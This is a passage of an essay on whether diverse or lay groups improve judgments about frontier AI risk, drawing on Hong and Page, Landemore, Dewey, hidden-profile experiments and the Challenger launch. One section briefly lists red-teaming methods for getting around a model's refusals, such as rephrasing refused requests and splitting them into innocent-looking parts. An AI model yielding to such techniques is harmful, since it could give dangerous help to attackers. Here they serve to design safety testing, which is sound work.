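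To prove the theorem, Hong and Page make the random group large enough to contain everyone needed to solve the problem, here Ann and Bob. They then make the candidate pool so large that its best *N*₁ members are all copies of Ann.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), illustrates the proof by assigning six solvers to the faces of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. In ten thousand throws, the best solver will come up well over a thousand times, so the best fifty chosen from those throws will all be copies of her. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers together with the best solver alone. Thompson calls the result trivial because the theorem's conditions already guarantee that all the solvers together succeed and that the best one sometimes fails.

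Thompson also found that the theorem was false as published, because it allowed two solutions to have the same value. Group members could then move back and forth between two equally good solutions without ever reaching the best one. Page replied that his diversity condition requires someone who can find a *better* solution, and Grim and colleagues consider the gap easy to close. They also cite a 2017 reply by Kuehn as showing that Thompson's other criticisms do little to undermine how political theorists use the result.

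Kuehn's conclusion is defensible if theorists use the theorem only to show that Ann gains nothing from working with a copy of herself. It is harder to defend for the example that introduces Hong and Page's paper, in which an organisation tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the top 20 scorers and 20 people picked at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem does not cover the top 20 applicants, because they are different people. Hong and Page call the identical copies an artefact of the simplified version they prove, and write that the best solvers are only similar in a more general version. Evidence about the applicants must come from the simulation, which does not satisfy the theorem's conditions but does compare groups of different solvers.

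### Why the random groups win, and when they lose

Thompson reproduced the simulation's results but rejected diversity as the explanation. If diversity caused the random groups' success, she reasoned, the most diverse groups should do best. She built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and all of them scored below the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms.

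Grim and colleagues trace her result to the measure of diversity, which counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although both solvers try the same three steps. They argue that coverage is what matters, meaning how many of the available step sizes the group's members have between them. Groups they built to maximise coverage did significantly better than random groups.

The solvers that Thompson lists from her own run, with steps up to 20, fit this explanation. Her ten best use only 10 of the 20 step sizes between them, and several are the same three numbers in a different order. Her ten random solvers use 19, which is unusually high, but ten random solvers still cover about 16 on average.

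Random groups stop beating groups of the best solvers when skill carries over from one problem to the next. Because Hong and Page's values are completely random, a solver who does well on one ring is no more likely than anyone else to do well on another. Grim and colleagues found that step sizes 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best solvers on one ring and in none of the best on the next two. They describe such solvers as lucky rather than expert, since an expert should do well on new problems of the same kind.

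To model expertise, they gave neighbouring points similar values. They set random values at intervals along the ring and joined them with straight lines, creating slopes a solver could climb. A ring's smoothness is the average interval between the set points. On smoother rings, the same solvers kept doing well. Nearly all of the best had a step of 1, which let them follow any slope to its top, and as smoothness increased most also had a step of 12, which let them jump across a valley. With step sizes up to 12, groups of the best solvers beat random groups once smoothness passed 4, by a small but consistent margin (0.760 against 0.756 at a smoothness of 6).

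Random groups again outperformed groups of the best solvers when solvers had more methods to choose from. At a smoothness of 8, random groups did better once step sizes ran up to 24. Grim and colleagues found that, as a rough rule, random groups do better when the largest step size is at least three times the smoothness. In their tests with groups of three, six and nine, the best solvers did better in smaller groups and random solvers did better in larger ones.

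We have no ready measure of how smooth a real problem is, so it is hard to know which of these results applies to it. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a separate replication, accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but concludes that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

### From diverse to numerous

In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2012) turns Hong and Page's result into an argument for democracy. She argues that citizens discussing a public problem are searching for a solution together, so a group with varied ways of thinking should find better ones than a group of cleverer people who think alike. The easiest way to get that variety, she says, is to include more people. She calls this generalisation "Numbers Trumps Ability" and holds that, up to a point, it applies even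 if the newcomers lower the group's average ability. Since very large groups cannot hold a discussion, she favours choosing representatives by lot, which would reproduce the population's variety on a small scale.

Her main example is a bridge in New Haven where people kept getting mugged. Residents organised patrols, and the police parked a car nearby, but the muggings resumed whenever the car was away. Someone at a meeting suggested lighting the bridge. A technician explained that a high-voltage system under it made electric lights difficult, so another participant asked about solar lamps. When the city's accountant objected to the cost, someone proposed applying for federal money. The city installed three lamps, and by November 2010 nobody had reported another mugging there.

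Landemore uses the story to show how non-experts can outperform experts, in this case the police. But the technician and the accountant were specialists too, and without them the group might have settled on a plan that the city could not carry out. The example supports mixing different kinds of knowledge at least as much as adding more people.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from favoring diverse groups to favoring larger ones. Landemore admits that larger groups are not always more diverse and claims only that they are more likely to be more diverse than less. Even when they are more diverse, the gains soon run out. If there are 20 possible step sizes, a group of 20 random solvers covers about 19 of them on average, so expanding the group to 500 adds only about one more. Adding members also cannot supply a method that nobody in the population has.

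Romaniega adds that Landemore leaves out several of the theorem's conditions, such as the assumption that copies of the best solver achieve no more together than one does alone. His more important objection is to her claim that an uninformed participant may slow a discussion but cannot spoil its result. That claim is true in the model only because no solver ever makes a solution worse. Suppose Dee, who wrongly believes that the solution worth 50 is better than the one worth 100, joins Ann and Bob. Whenever they reach 100, she takes them back to 50, Bob and Ann work their way up again, and the group never settles on a solution.

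Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which members can contradict one another and end in deadlock. In it, a less diverse group whose members never make a solution worse outperforms a fully diverse group with a slight loss of ability. He uses the theorem to show that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result, and does not claim that it describes real politics any better. He argues that the sensible policy within Landemore's framework would be to include everyone whose ability is above some threshold, which is a version of rule by the knowledgeable.

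Landemore openly assumes that the group can evaluate any proposed solution accurately and with little effort, as if it could consult an "oracle". This assumption keeps people like Dee from doing harm in her argument. The New Haven group came close to having an oracle, because a technician could say whether a plan was feasible and everyone could see whether the muggings stopped. Without such checks, a bad proposal made confidently can replace a good one, and each additional member who cannot tell them apart makes this more likely.

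Landemore grants that picking people deliberately for their different ways of thinking would be better than choosing them by lot if the problems were known in advance. For an economic crisis, she would want economically knowledgeable people from rival schools of thought. She argues for choosing legislators by lot because a legislature sits for years, and nobody can foresee what problems it will face or which ways of thinking it will need. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) recalls the sophist Protagoras, who observed that the Athenians listened only to craftsmen about how to construct a building or a warship but let anyone speak about the public good.

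### Searching for dangers in a model

Landemore's argument applies best to the parts of AI risk assessment that consist of searching, such as testing what a model can do, which is judgment (a) in the release example. A tester looking for dangerous help might rephrase a refused request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or connect the model to other software. Testers can immediately see whether the model refused, and one can build on another's partial success, much as in the relay.

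The group still needs someone who can recognise a real success, and only people with the right training can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work. Citizens could help get answers out of the model as long as virologists then checked them. These searches are also better at revealing danger than at establishing safety, because one working procedure shows that the model can give serious help, while a hundred failed attempts may mean only that nobody tried the right approach.

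Listing the ways people could misuse a model is also a search task, but every realistic danger belongs on the list, so the group doesn't need to converge on one best answer as it does on the ring. Each participant who thinks of a new danger adds to the list, and someone who knows the subject can remove the impossible ones. Coverage therefore matters even more than in Hong and Page's simulation.

Whether randomly chosen citizens provide that coverage depends on how common the relevant knowledge is. If one adult in ten has experience that would help spot a particular kind of fraud, a mini-public of 100 people will almost certainly include someone who has it. But if spotting a route to a biological weapon takes experience of screening orders at a company that makes DNA, and one adult in 2,000 has that experience, the chance that the group includes such a person is only about 5 percent. An organiser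 who knows that this experience matters can invite someone who has it.

For the biological weapons question, the argument favours varied specialists: virologists, people who screen DNA orders, security analysts, and testers who are good at getting around a model's refusals. Landemore's reason for choosing by lot is weak here, because a developer can convene a different panel for each kind of danger. She mentions this option but sets it aside for legislatures. Her argument is stronger for dangers nobody has foreseen, and for misuse that ordinary people encounter, such as scams or harassment. Affected people could also help list who would be harmed, which is part of judgment (c).

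Specialists would still need to differ in method. Skill at testing one model probably carries over to the next, and Grim and colleagues' results suggest that in such cases the people with the best records are a good choice unless there are many possible methods. Nobody has measured how many useful ways there are to probe a frontier model, but the number presumably grows as models gain new abilities. Five excellent testers who all learned the same techniques at one company might still get stuck in the same places.

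The model does not cover estimating the likelihood of harm, judgment (b). If one panel member proposes 1 percent and another 10 percent, the group cannot test both numbers and keep the better one, as the relay requires. A thorough search for routes to an attack can still improve the estimate, since forecasters cannot account for a route they have not thought of.

The argument also cannot establish how much risk a group should accept, which is judgment (d). All of Hong and Page's solvers use the same value function, and Landemore warns that differences in values would make the search harder. People who disagree about how bad an attack is compared with a needless delay may rank the same options differently, and discussing more options would not resolve this.

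The theorem cannot apply to a plain choice between releasing a model and withholding it, even when everyone's values agree. Suppose withholding is the better option. Nobody who starts there will leave it, so the difficulty condition requires every solver to get stuck at release. This contradicts the diversity condition, which requires at least one solver who does not get stuck there. A developer could widen the choice by considering staged releases, access for vetted researchers only, or different safeguards. A varied group might then find a plan that nobody had proposed, but its members would still have to agree on how bad each kind of harm is before they could recognise the plan as an improvement.

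## Knowledge spread among many people and whether discussion brings it out

Hong and Page's solvers all see the same ring and differ only in how they search it. People in real groups also know different facts, and those who live with a policy's effects often know things its designers do not. Affected people might therefore improve a panel's judgment by bringing evidence its specialists lack, even if they interpret evidence less well than the specialists do. But this works only if the panel hears what they know and uses it.

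### The wearer and the shoemaker

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey compared citizens to people who wear shoes. The wearer knows that the shoe pinches and where, while the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. Dewey thought that a class of experts cut off from everyone else would lose touch with the problems they were supposed to solve. In his picture, citizens report a problem, experts propose a remedy, and citizens then report whether it worked, so the two groups don't compete to answer the same question.

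The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed this idea in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), which compares Dewey's account with Condorcet's jury theorem and with Hong and Page's result. She prefers Dewey's account because it explains why democracies need varied participants, why they combine voting with discussion, and why they need feedback such as elections and protests. In Condorcet's model, voters don't talk to one another or find out how their last decision turned out. Anderson's main example is community forestry in South Asia, where women gather much of the firewood but men dominate the groups that manage the forests. The groups made rules without drawing on what the women knew about the forest and what households needed from it, and some of those rules were unworkable.

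In *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy*, Van Bouwel uses the point about feedback to argue against rule by the knowledgeable. He asks how experts could improve their decisions without information from the people they decide for. He describes a French muscular dystrophy association founded by parents after scientists told them that little could be done for their children. A board of parents directs the association's scientific council and decides when to move from basic research to applications. Although the parents didn't know more genetics than the scientists, they knew what would make their children's lives longer and easier.

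Scholars dispute whether Dewey offers an epistemic argument. He measured success by whether people, on reflection, were satisfied with the practical results, rather than by an independent standard of correctness. Festenstein's *Does Dewey have an epistemic argument for democracy* describes a broad coalition of sceptics, including followers of Hannah Arendt and John Rawls, who want to separate values such as truth from politics. But Dewey's shoe example supports the narrower claim that affected people know facts that bear on questions with right answers, and this claim does not depend on his theory of truth. Two well-documented cases show how far it holds.

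### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, describes what followed, based on long interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers. Scientists first said the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the restrictions across Britain covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, though Wynne's figure is just over 4,000 farms. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when he wrote.

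The three-week forecast was wrong because it was based on the wrong kind of soil. Scientists had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it so that plants cannot take it up. On that model, the lambs would eat contaminated grass once and then recover. But the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and back into the lambs.

Scientists, not the farmers, discovered this error over the next two years, as they tried to explain why contamination stayed high. The farmers knew about sheep and hill farming. To test whether the mineral bentonite would lock up the caesium, scientists spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep inside them. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition in a small enclosure, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned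 the experiment for the reason the farmers had given. Even Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book modelled on Wynne's study, accepts that the scientists ignored the farmers' advice about the experiment.

Other local knowledge went unused. Farmers knew that they couldn't keep whole flocks on the cleaner valley grass, and that contamination could differ between fields on one farm, a difference hidden by official averages. They were also used to planning around uncertainty, whereas the scientists made confident predictions that kept failing. *The science of the lambs* opens a chapter on the affair with a quote from a local farmers' representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

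Frontier AI developers can make the same kind of mistake as the soil scientists. A developer tests a model under some conditions and predicts how it will behave under others, and people who work in those other conditions may know why the prediction will fail. For example, a nurse may know that nobody at the clinic has time to check an AI system's summaries, although the developer's safety case assumes someone will.

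The farmers' warning was reliable because they had kept such sheep for years. Nobody has comparable experience of an unreleased AI model. The farmers' experience also didn't teach them the soil chemistry, so one more chemist who had worked on upland peat would probably have improved the forecast more than a hundred more farmers.

### AIDS activists and drug trials

Unlike the farmers, American AIDS activists succeeded in getting their advice heard, as the sociologist Steven Epstein described in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). In the 1980s, trials of possible AIDS drugs had strict rules. They often excluded people who took other medicines, and they gave some patients a placebo. Activists knew how patients with a fatal illness behaved in these trials. Some patients had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, some shared pills with other participants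 so that everyone had a better chance of getting some of it, and some secretly took other treatments.

These facts affected the trials' accuracy, because comparing a drug group with a placebo group is misleading if the placebo group is taking the drug. The activists argued that trials with looser rules would be more humane and would give more reliable results, since patients would have less reason to cheat. They also argued that studying "pure" patients who took nothing else would reveal little about the people doctors actually treated.

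Protests got the activists a hearing, but the activists became influential because they learned the language of virology and trial design. They also found allies among statisticians who already doubted that strict trials were best. By the early 1990s activists sat on the committees of the federal network that ran the trials, and researchers had relaxed some of the trial rules.

The activists also made mistakes, such as campaigning in the late 1980s for access to dextran sulfate, which later tests showed the body barely absorbs when taken by mouth. They knew how patients behaved, but they could not tell from that which drugs worked.

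People who use AI systems every day could correct testers in much the same way. Developers estimate a model's danger partly by assuming how people will use it, and users may know that those assumptions are wrong, for instance because people share accounts or pass around ways to get past a model's refusals. The activists' example gives less support to adding randomly chosen citizens. The most influential activists chose to take part, many were well educated, and they spent years on the subject because their lives or their friends' lives depended on it. They also learned from published research, whereas developers don't publish much of the evidence about frontier models.

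### Why groups fail to use what their members know

A group may never discuss its most important facts, even when everyone is willing to listen. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in an experiment in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest were neutral.

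When every member read everything, 83 percent of the groups chose A. In another version, Stasser and Titus divided the facts so that each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all of B's good points but only one of its four bad ones. Together, the members of each group still had every fact. Before discussion, about a quarter of the students preferred A and most preferred B. After discussion, only 24 percent of the groups chose A. This arrangement, in which the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members, became known as a hidden profile.

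A similar thing could happen to a panel that advises on the release of an AI model. Suppose all four members have read the developer's report, which gives three reassuring facts: the model refused nearly all dangerous requests, it did worse than specialists on laboratory questions, and earlier versions caused no known harm. Each member also knows one worrying fact that the others don't:

- A virologist knows that the model explains well the one step at which novices usually fail.
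- A specialist who screens DNA orders knows that some suppliers do not check for the relevant sequences.
- A security analyst knows of a group that has been looking for this kind of help.
- A hospital doctor knows that local hospitals would take weeks to recognise the first cases.

If all seven facts carry equal weight, each member sees the same three facts in favour of release and a different one against, so all four vote to release the model. But together they hold four facts against release and only three in favour. Neither voting nor averaging can correct this, because both combine people's conclusions, not the facts behind them.

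Discussion might not correct it either. In a later paper, Stasser and Titus proposed a simple model of why. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *m*, and *n* people know it, the group hears it with probability

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If *m* is 0.3, the panel hears each fact from the report 76 percent of the time but each private fact only 30 percent of the time. A member will oppose release only if she hears all three of the others' private facts, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. Even if *m* is 0.8, the chance is only 51 percent. Since the members start out in agreement, they may also see little reason to keep talking.

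This result is fairly robust. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups whose facts were scattered among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all knew everything. Hearing the facts isn't always enough, because people tend to discount information that conflicts with the view they already hold. But experimenters design hidden profiles so that the shared facts mislead. When the shared facts favor the best option, a group that mostly discusses them will choose well. Nobody knows how often real panels face a hidden profile.

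Some changes to how a discussion is set up help bring out what individual members know. Stasser and Dennis Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery and found that they identified the culprit more often if they believed the clues were sufficient to prove who did it. Stasser also found that groups discussed more of the facts that only one member knew when members were told in advance who was the expert on what. The organiser of an AI panel could tell the others that the doctor is there because of what she knows about hospitals, and ask every member before the discussion to write down what the developer's report leaves out. But the organiser can't tell members that their evidence is sufficient, because for many questions about AI risk it isn't.

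### When discussion makes estimates better or worse

The hidden-profile experiments concern choices between options. For numerical estimates, the evidence on discussion is mixed. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of such things as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students answered each question five times, and some saw other people's answers between rounds. Those students' estimates converged, but their average was no more accurate. They also became more confident, although the group had learned nothing new.

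Suppose, for example, that the true value is 10 and three people guess 9, 13 and 20, an average of 14. If each moves halfway towards the average, their guesses become 11.5, 13.5 and 17. The average is still 14, but the guesses are closer together and all now lie above the true value. To someone who sees only the second round, the group looks more certain and less likely to be wrong.

The average improves if the most accurate people move least. In the example, if the person who guessed 9 ignores the others while they move halfway, the average falls to about 13.2. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found this pattern in online networks of 40 people. When each person was connected to four others and saw their average answer, the group's average became more accurate, because people with better estimates revised them less. When everyone saw the answer of one central person,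 the group moved towards that answer whether it was good or bad. The group's judgment therefore depends heavily on who speaks first and most. On an AI panel that is likely to be the developer's representative, since the other members would find it hard to contradict the person who ran the tests.

Face-to-face debate gave better results in a study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018). At an event in Buenos Aires, more than 5,000 people wrote down answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then debated some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first guesses. Participants in a follow-up experiment reported mainly sharing arguments, which could explain why they did better than Lorenz's students, who saw only numbers. The groups also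 couldn't influence one another, so their errors stayed partly unrelated.

This suggests that an organiser should collect private estimates first, hold debates in several small groups that don't communicate, and then average the results. It's less clear that this would work for estimating the likelihood of an AI-assisted attack. When a group of five estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower, one member may know that it is about as tall as a building they have visited, and the others can see why that helps. Few facts about a future attack are so clearly relevant. Skilled forecasters and AI specialists who exchanged arguments for months did not converge on the size of the risk.

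Discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to push them further in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, to talk about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterwards the groups' views were more extreme and more uniform, and the two cities' views were further apart.

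A more extreme view isn't necessarily less accurate. If five people each have a different reason to think a model is dangerous, they should all be more worried after hearing one another. But if their worry rests on shared evidence, such as one alarming article, they would be wrong to grow more confident. A panel of worried citizens and a panel of relaxed engineers could therefore end their separate discussions further apart than they began, without either having learned anything. Mixing the two groups reduces this risk, as long as the citizens speak up.

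### Voters, novices and AI

In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco to discuss AI safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), give four reasons for collective input. One, which is also Dewey's, is that critical information about AI safety is often "distributed across diverse stakeholders", and affected communities know about failures that developers miss. Another is that outsiders can offset developers' conflicts of interest. The other two, that people should have a say in systems that affect them and that participation strengthens public laboratories and independent research, are mostly not about accuracy.

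François and colleagues describe failures that people with direct experience of a system would notice. Transcription tools have invented medical treatments in patients' records. Early versions of a Google tool for detecting abusive comments rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", and the tool also appears to block more content in German than in other languages. The proceedings concentrate on unintended harm and on misuse by people with little skill, and leave advanced attacks for separate work. They do not test whether collective input catches more failures than the developers' own checks, and most of the people who made the case for affected communities were experts.

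*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) shows that the American public and AI researchers judge the risks differently. In October 2023, 118 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences and 396 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, from job losses to human extinction, over the next decade or two. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than researchers did, with an especially large difference for the impact of misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons. Voters were also more inclined to slow AI development. Both groups rated existential harms as less likely than economic ones but more damaging.

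Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that it is "indeterminate" whether the experts underestimate the risks or the voters overestimate them. Experts might play down harms that their own work could cause, and voters might overrate vivid ones such as terrorism. If voters knew something about misuse that the researchers didn't, their answers could be evidence, but the survey did not collect their reasons. The median respondent took about ten minutes to give 36 ratings, or at most 17 seconds each, so the answers probably reflect general impressions more than particular knowledge. About 1.5 percent of the 8,000 researchers invited completed the survey, and knowing machine learning doesn't make them experts on terrorism. The survey is therefore a reason to ask voters what they know, but not to move the experts' estimates towards theirs.

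Few researchers have observed people without technical knowledge working through evidence about an AI system. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people to consider an algorithm that Austria's employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. Thirty-one worked in eight groups and 12 worked alone. All could consult 36 short explanations of the system. They then answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker and decided whether the agency should use the algorithm.

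People who worked alone answered more of the factual questions correctly, averaging about 3.2 out of 4 against 2.2 for those in groups. Several of them calculated the job-seeker's exact score, which no group did. The comparison is imperfect because people working alone had more time to read and answer, and nearly all of them had university degrees, compared with about half of the group members. It still shows that a group can hold a discussion without anyone doing the arithmetic.

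Seven of the eight groups rejected the algorithm. In one of them, three of the four members had first favoured it. One of them read how the system weighted each characteristic and told the others that it favoured men and counted caring duties only for women. All three changed their minds. Discussion worked here as Dewey would have hoped, because one person found the decisive fact and the others saw its importance at once.

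The group that accepted the algorithm consisted of retired volunteers. Three of its four members opposed the algorithm at first but drifted into agreement, and one of them voted yes while saying they leaned towards no. The job-seekers, whom the algorithm would have scored, struggled most with the material. One claimed to be too stupid for the task, and another said there was nothing left to add. Schmude and colleagues blame both the difficult texts and the atmosphere in these groups. If the job-seekers knew something decisive about how the agency treats people, this format was unlikely to bring it out.

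The Austrian system was also far easier to examine than a frontier model. It used a standard statistical formula with a weight for each characteristic, and a person without training could read the weights and object to them. A frontier model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that even its developers can't read in this way.

### Which AI harms this knowledge reaches

Affected people's knowledge is most useful for judging what happens when a system is used in a particular place. They know how people use it, including in ways the developer did not plan for. Teachers can say whether students check what an AI tutor tells them, and social workers can say whether their clients could appeal against an automated decision. Local people may also know how a system could be misused. Staff at a rural bank may know that their older customers trust any caller who speaks the local dialect, and a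 developer would learn more about the danger of a voice-cloning tool from this than from a general test of its quality.

They also know most about effects on a community, which are part of judgment (c) in the release example. If an attacker used the model to make a pathogen, hospital staff could say how many patients they could isolate, and residents could say how many people could not stay home from work. Neither group would need to understand how the model works. An organiser who wants this knowledge should invite such people directly, since random selection for a mini-public may miss them.

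This kind of knowledge does not extend to a model's hidden capabilities, which are part of judgment (a). Nobody learns in daily life whether an unreleased model can guide a novice past the hardest step in making a pathogen. The panel example worked only because the virologist already knew what the model could explain, which she could have learned only by testing it or reading about someone else's tests. If a model can do something that no tester has managed to make it do, discussion cannot bring that out, because no participant knows it.

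Users often find capabilities that developers missed, but usually after release. This limits Dewey's argument, since his citizens report that the shoe pinches once they are wearing it. For most harms that is soon enough. A school can stop using a bad tutor, and a developer can retrain a filter that blocks too much German. But reports made after a pandemic would come too late to prevent it. Dewey's argument therefore supports releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group of users and a good system for reporting incidents, more strongly than it supports consulting the public before the first release. Staged release helps with a dangerous capability only if it appears in some smaller way while few people have access.

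## Shared blind spots and interests among AI specialists

Discussion can bring out a fact that only one member of a group knows, but it cannot correct a mistaken assumption that every member shares. The last of the four epistemic arguments for wider participation is that outsiders can catch such errors. This argument holds only if insiders tend to err in the same direction and the outsiders who join can see the error.

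### How specialists come to err in one direction

The simplest cause of shared blind spots is similar training. A team of machine learning engineers may carefully check a model's answers but never ask whether the computer it runs on is really cut off from the internet. A network administrator would probably ask this early on.

Self-selection can skew a field's average estimate of a risk even when nobody in the field reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people have thought about some AI danger. Half put its probability at 2 percent and half at 10 percent, so their average is 6 percent. People who find the danger alarming are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so 10 of the first half and 50 of the second become safety researchers, whose average estimate is about 8.7 percent. If a company that builds the technology instead hires 50 from the first half and 10 from the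 second, because worried people are less likely to apply, the average there is about 3.3 percent. Five out of six people in each group share the same estimate, though nobody has changed their mind. An observer therefore can't tell which way a self-selected group errs without knowing what drew people in.

Financial stakes can distort a decision without distorting anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose, as in the release example, that the harm from releasing a dangerous model is 99 times worse than a needless delay, so a release is justified only if the probability of danger is below 1 percent. If a company bears the whole loss from withholding a harmless model but expects to bear only a tenth of the harm from releasing a dangerous one, its own limit rises to about 9 percent. An outsider who checked only the company's probability estimate would miss this. Stakes can also affect the estimate,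 since people whose income depends on a release have a reason to question an alarming test result more closely than a reassuring one.

Similarly, people who have approved something before may find it hard to refuse it now, because refusing would suggest they were wrong the first time.

### The Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how earlier approvals shaped the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing its seven crew, because rubber seals called O-rings in a booster rocket failed after a cold night. The design was meant to keep hot gas from damaging these seals, but engineers had found damage to one as early as 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They investigated, identified a plausible cause, judged that the joint still had enough safety margin, and accepted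 the damage as a tolerable risk. When later flights returned with more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

The philosopher Huw Price puts more weight on interests. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) recounts the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's launch, when engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled". One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at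 about 1 in 100. The shuttle's record could not show which figure was right, because even at 1 in 100 there is a 79 percent chance of getting through 24 launches without a loss.

These two accounts point to different remedies. If NASA's interests were the problem, anyone without a stake who listened to the engineers would have made a better decision. But if Vaughan is right, listening to the engineers in earlier years would not have helped much, because they had helped to approve the same joint repeatedly. Both problems seem to have been present. Even on the night before the launch, neither side compared the temperatures of flights with seal damage to those of flights without it. The presidential commission made that comparison after the accident. All four launches with seal temperatures of 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If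 temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300.

A statistician who knew nothing about rockets could have made that comparison if given the data. The case is therefore good evidence for adding specialists from other fields and weaker evidence for adding randomly chosen citizens, though a citizen might have asked why NASA kept accepting damage that the design was supposed to prevent.

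### A narrow field

Specialists can also share values and definitions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), two researchers at leading institutes for the study of existential risk, criticised their own field on these grounds. (Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.) They argued that existing ways of studying such risks were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. The difficulties they listed included accommodating different values, finding precise definitions, and allowing for the dangers of exceptional measures that people might take to prevent a catastrophe.

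Cremer and Kemp mainly criticized what they call the Techno-Utopian Approach. In the highlights of a 2024 reprint, they write that this approach dominates the field, that most people do not share its values, and that it suits elites who themselves contribute to the risk. The approach defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a very large amount of value rather than as human extinction. This definition draws on utilitarian ethics, transhumanism (the hope that technology will greatly enhance human beings), and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Under this definition, it could count as a catastrophe if humanity survived for a million years without developing advanced technology.

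Most of this criticism concerns how bad different outcomes are and how much risk is acceptable (judgments (c) and (d) in the release example). A person with unusual values can still be good at estimating probabilities. But a definition also affects which dangers people look for. Researchers who count only permanent catastrophes may spend little time on an attack that would kill ten million people but leave civilisation standing, so their list of possible attacks may have gaps. Such gaps would make their risk estimates less accurate, and specialists in epidemics or disaster relief could help fill them.

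Some readers replied that democratic methods might suit decisions about governing a technology but would be a poor way to choose which research to fund, because majorities would rarely back long shots and a cause that most people already supported would not be neglected. One reader asked whether a citizens' assembly briefed by a funder's own staff would choose very differently from the staff. This is a weakness in the case for mini-publics. Randomly chosen citizens do not share the staff's careers or values, but if the staff choose the evidence, the citizens will probably share the staff's mistakes about the facts.

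Cremer also published a post about the paper's reception, *Democratising Risk - or how EA deals with critics* (2021). EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of this research. She wrote that senior scholars had privately worried that researchers would lose their funding if they criticized the movement's central figures. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, agreement in the field's published work is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who disagreed had a reason to keep quiet.

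### Who assesses AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see anonymous summaries of one another's answers and reasons between rounds. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three.

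Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 91 were from North America and 76 from Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Of the 227 who gave an employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 worked for governments, and nine worked for frontier AI companies. The recruitment method probably made the group more alike. Saeri and colleagues drew up an invitation list from conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people nominate themselves. To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant professional experience or three substantive research contributions. Someone who had looked into AI risk and concluded that it was not worth a career would be unlikely to meet either condition.

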